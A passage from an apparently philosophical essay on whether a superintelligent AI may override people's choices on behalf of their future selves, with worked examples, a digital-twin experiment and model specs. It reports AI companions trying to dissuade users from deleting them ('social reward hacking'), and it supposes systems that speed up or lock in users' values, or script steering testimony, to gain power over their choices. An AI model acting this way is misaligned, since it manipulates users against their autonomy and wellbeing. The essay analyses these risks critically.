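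Carroll and colleagues propose that the system may act only if every set of preferences it could bring about in the person would rate the action at least as highly as doing nothing. If it could turn the smoker into someone who valued smoking, that possible man would have a veto. So would the smoker as he is now, if he understands the risk and still prefers to smoke. The test would therefore forbid nearly all the interference with competent adults that the argument from later selves was supposed to permit. Carroll and colleagues see this caution as a drawback because it can also rule out useful help, but it looks more like an advantage when a system is deciding whether to use force.

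Tying liberty to connectedness creates a further difficulty. If a person's claim to decide weakens as she changes, a system that wants to manage her life has a reason to change her faster. Suppose that constant conversation with it raises her yearly loss of connectedness from 3 to 7 per cent. She would then cross the cut-off of 0.5 in under ten years instead of 23, and the system could overrule many more of her choices. This could happen without the system intending it, since training might reward it for preventing harm, and it might find that people who change quickly are easier to protect.

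One repair is to ignore any loss of connectedness that the system has caused. For example, it could use the slower rate of 3 per cent even though she is changing at 7. This removes the incentive, but a woman whom the system had turned into a different person would then get less protection than one who had changed on her own.

Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's AI companions have already tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They use the term "social reward hacking" for when a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that serve its short-term objective but harm her long-term wellbeing. They worry about it most when neither the system nor the user intends it. They also ask whether AI companions should satisfy people's immediate wishes or challenge them for the sake of their future selves. They suggest that a companion could use evidence and rational persuasion,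 if the user wants this kind of help.

A system can also harm people by keeping them from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it gradually. Its advice pulls the user towards that estimate, which describes the person she used to be.

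A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the user's values are a point on a line, and an experience moves them from 0 to 10 while the assistant's estimate is still 0. At each step, the assistant's advice moves her values toward its estimate by a fifth of the gap, while learning moves its estimate toward her values by a tenth of the gap.

| Step | Her values | The assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|
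| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Eventually | 3.3 | 3.3 |

She ends up losing two-thirds of the change. In general she keeps *λ*/(*α* + *λ*) of it, where *λ* is the assistant's rate of learning and *α* is the strength of its influence. If the assistant learned four times as fast, she would keep two-thirds of it.

The full model also includes friends, random exploration and feedback from a changing world, which can all change her values again. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change, because a fixed strength of influence can keep individuals and groups holding values that no longer suit their circumstances. They base this conclusion on equations and simulations, but they also cite experiments showing that AI can change real people's views. In one, brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy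 theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Under Wilkinson's rule, lock-in has the odd effect of preserving a person's right to make harmful choices. If an assistant holds an 18-year-old smoker to his present values, he stays connected to his later self and so keeps his right to smoke. A superintelligence that wanted people to be free by this standard could lock in their values while they were young, which would prevent them from growing up.

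### Giving past, present and future selves a say

The system might avoid taking sides by giving every self some weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew worked out such a method for a person making her own decision. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes how he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour having become one. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. In LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves*, he says Parfit's view of persons partly inspired this idea.

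He argues that a person should rate each option by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves think of it. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to her present one, and some weight to past selves if she now benefits from their sacrifices.

Suppose the man who is thinking of joining the sect rates joining at 60 and staying out at 50. At 45 he would rate his life at 50 if he had joined and at 55 if he hadn't. For simplicity, this example leaves out his past selves. If his connectedness to the man of 45 is 0.54, the weights are about 0.65 for his present self and 0.35 for his future self.

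| Option | Present rating | Rating at 45 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 60 | 50 | 56.5 |
| Stay out | 50 | 55 | 51.8 |
| Stay out, after years of encouragement from the system | 50 | 75 | 58.8 |

Joining comes out better unless the superintelligence can make the man unusually pleased with life outside. Weighting therefore reduces what the system can gain by influencing him, since his present values keep most of the weight, but it doesn't remove the problem.

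As the man of 45 becomes less connected to the young man, Pettigrew gives the older man's opinion less weight in the young man's decision, whereas Wilkinson's rule gives outsiders more power to protect the older man. Both views can be true, because a good way of making one's own decision isn't necessarily one that others may enforce. But a superintelligence couldn't use Pettigrew's method to justify force merely by applying it better than the person does. A collective normally makes its own decisions, and disagreement among its members doesn't entitle an outsider to make them.

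### Conversations with a future self

A superintelligence could try to make people take their later selves seriously without overruling their choices. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each facing a decision such as whether to go to graduate school or get a job. Each participant named two options, answered questions about their life and hopes, and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. From the photograph and recording, the software made a talking portrait that looked and sounded like the participant thirty years older. A language model wrote memories for the portrait, as if it had lived with one of the options, and answered the participant's questions.

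The researchers assigned people at random to five groups. One group met a future self who had chosen A, one met a future self who had chosen B, and one met both. A fourth met these two and a third self, who had taken an option the software invented. For a student torn between medicine and engineering, for example, the third self might be a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought the decision over in their usual way. Conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes, and then everyone chose again.

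| Future selves met | People | What they did | Rate | Rate among controls | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | .068 |
| B only | 39 | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | .054 |
| A and B | 38 | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% | .015 |
| A, B and a new option | 40 | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | .019 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the conversations had no effect, and researchers usually require a figure below .05. The results for people who met only one future self are above .05, although the paper's summary describes them as significant. The other two results are below .05, but the numbers are small. Thirteen people who met both selves changed their minds, compared with four in the control group, and eight people took up the new option, compared with one.

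Poonsiriwong and colleagues also measured how much people felt in control of their actions, how torn they felt, and how close they felt to their future selves. No group improved on these measures significantly more than the controls. The controls also came to feel closer to their future selves, with their average rising from 3.80 to 4.16, so thinking about the future may have been enough to produce this change. Participants who had changed their minds had weaker intentions to follow through. The experiment measured what people preferred after the conversation rather than what they did months later.

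The most important detail for the smoker is that the researchers wrote the memories by having the model imagine how each option could turn out well. That is reasonable for a choice between two good careers, but a smoker needs to hear that he may not be able to climb stairs. A superintelligence could give him a more honest picture by letting him meet several possible versions of himself at 68, with each outcome represented in proportion to its probability. One would be breathless and regret smoking, another would be breathless without regret, and another would be healthy. He could also meet a version who had quit at 30 and still missed it.

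Showing the smoker only the breathless man would steer him. Mill allowed people to argue and plead with the smoker, so a frightening conversation isn't coercion, but in this case the system would have written the testimony itself. The system might also treat the simulated old man's objection as proof that the smoker is harming someone who doesn't consent. Schofield's account of duties to oneself shows why this would be wrong, since only the man himself, once he is old, can release his younger self or refuse to. The simulation can inform the smoker's decision, but its objection doesn't give the system grounds to override it.

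AI companies already have to decide how their models should treat choices like his. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and to lean towards autonomy when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document, allowed its models to push back when a request conflicted with the user's long-term goals, while respecting his final decision.

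Both documents concern assistants that can argue with people or decline to help, which is far less power than a superintelligence is imagined to have. Even so, Anthropic's rule relies on the ordinary meaning of "only himself". A model that accepted Parfit's argument could follow the same rule and reach the opposite result, because it would count the smoker at 68 as somebody else. Developers who want the smoker to keep his choice would have to specify that a person's later selves are not third parties, however much he changes.
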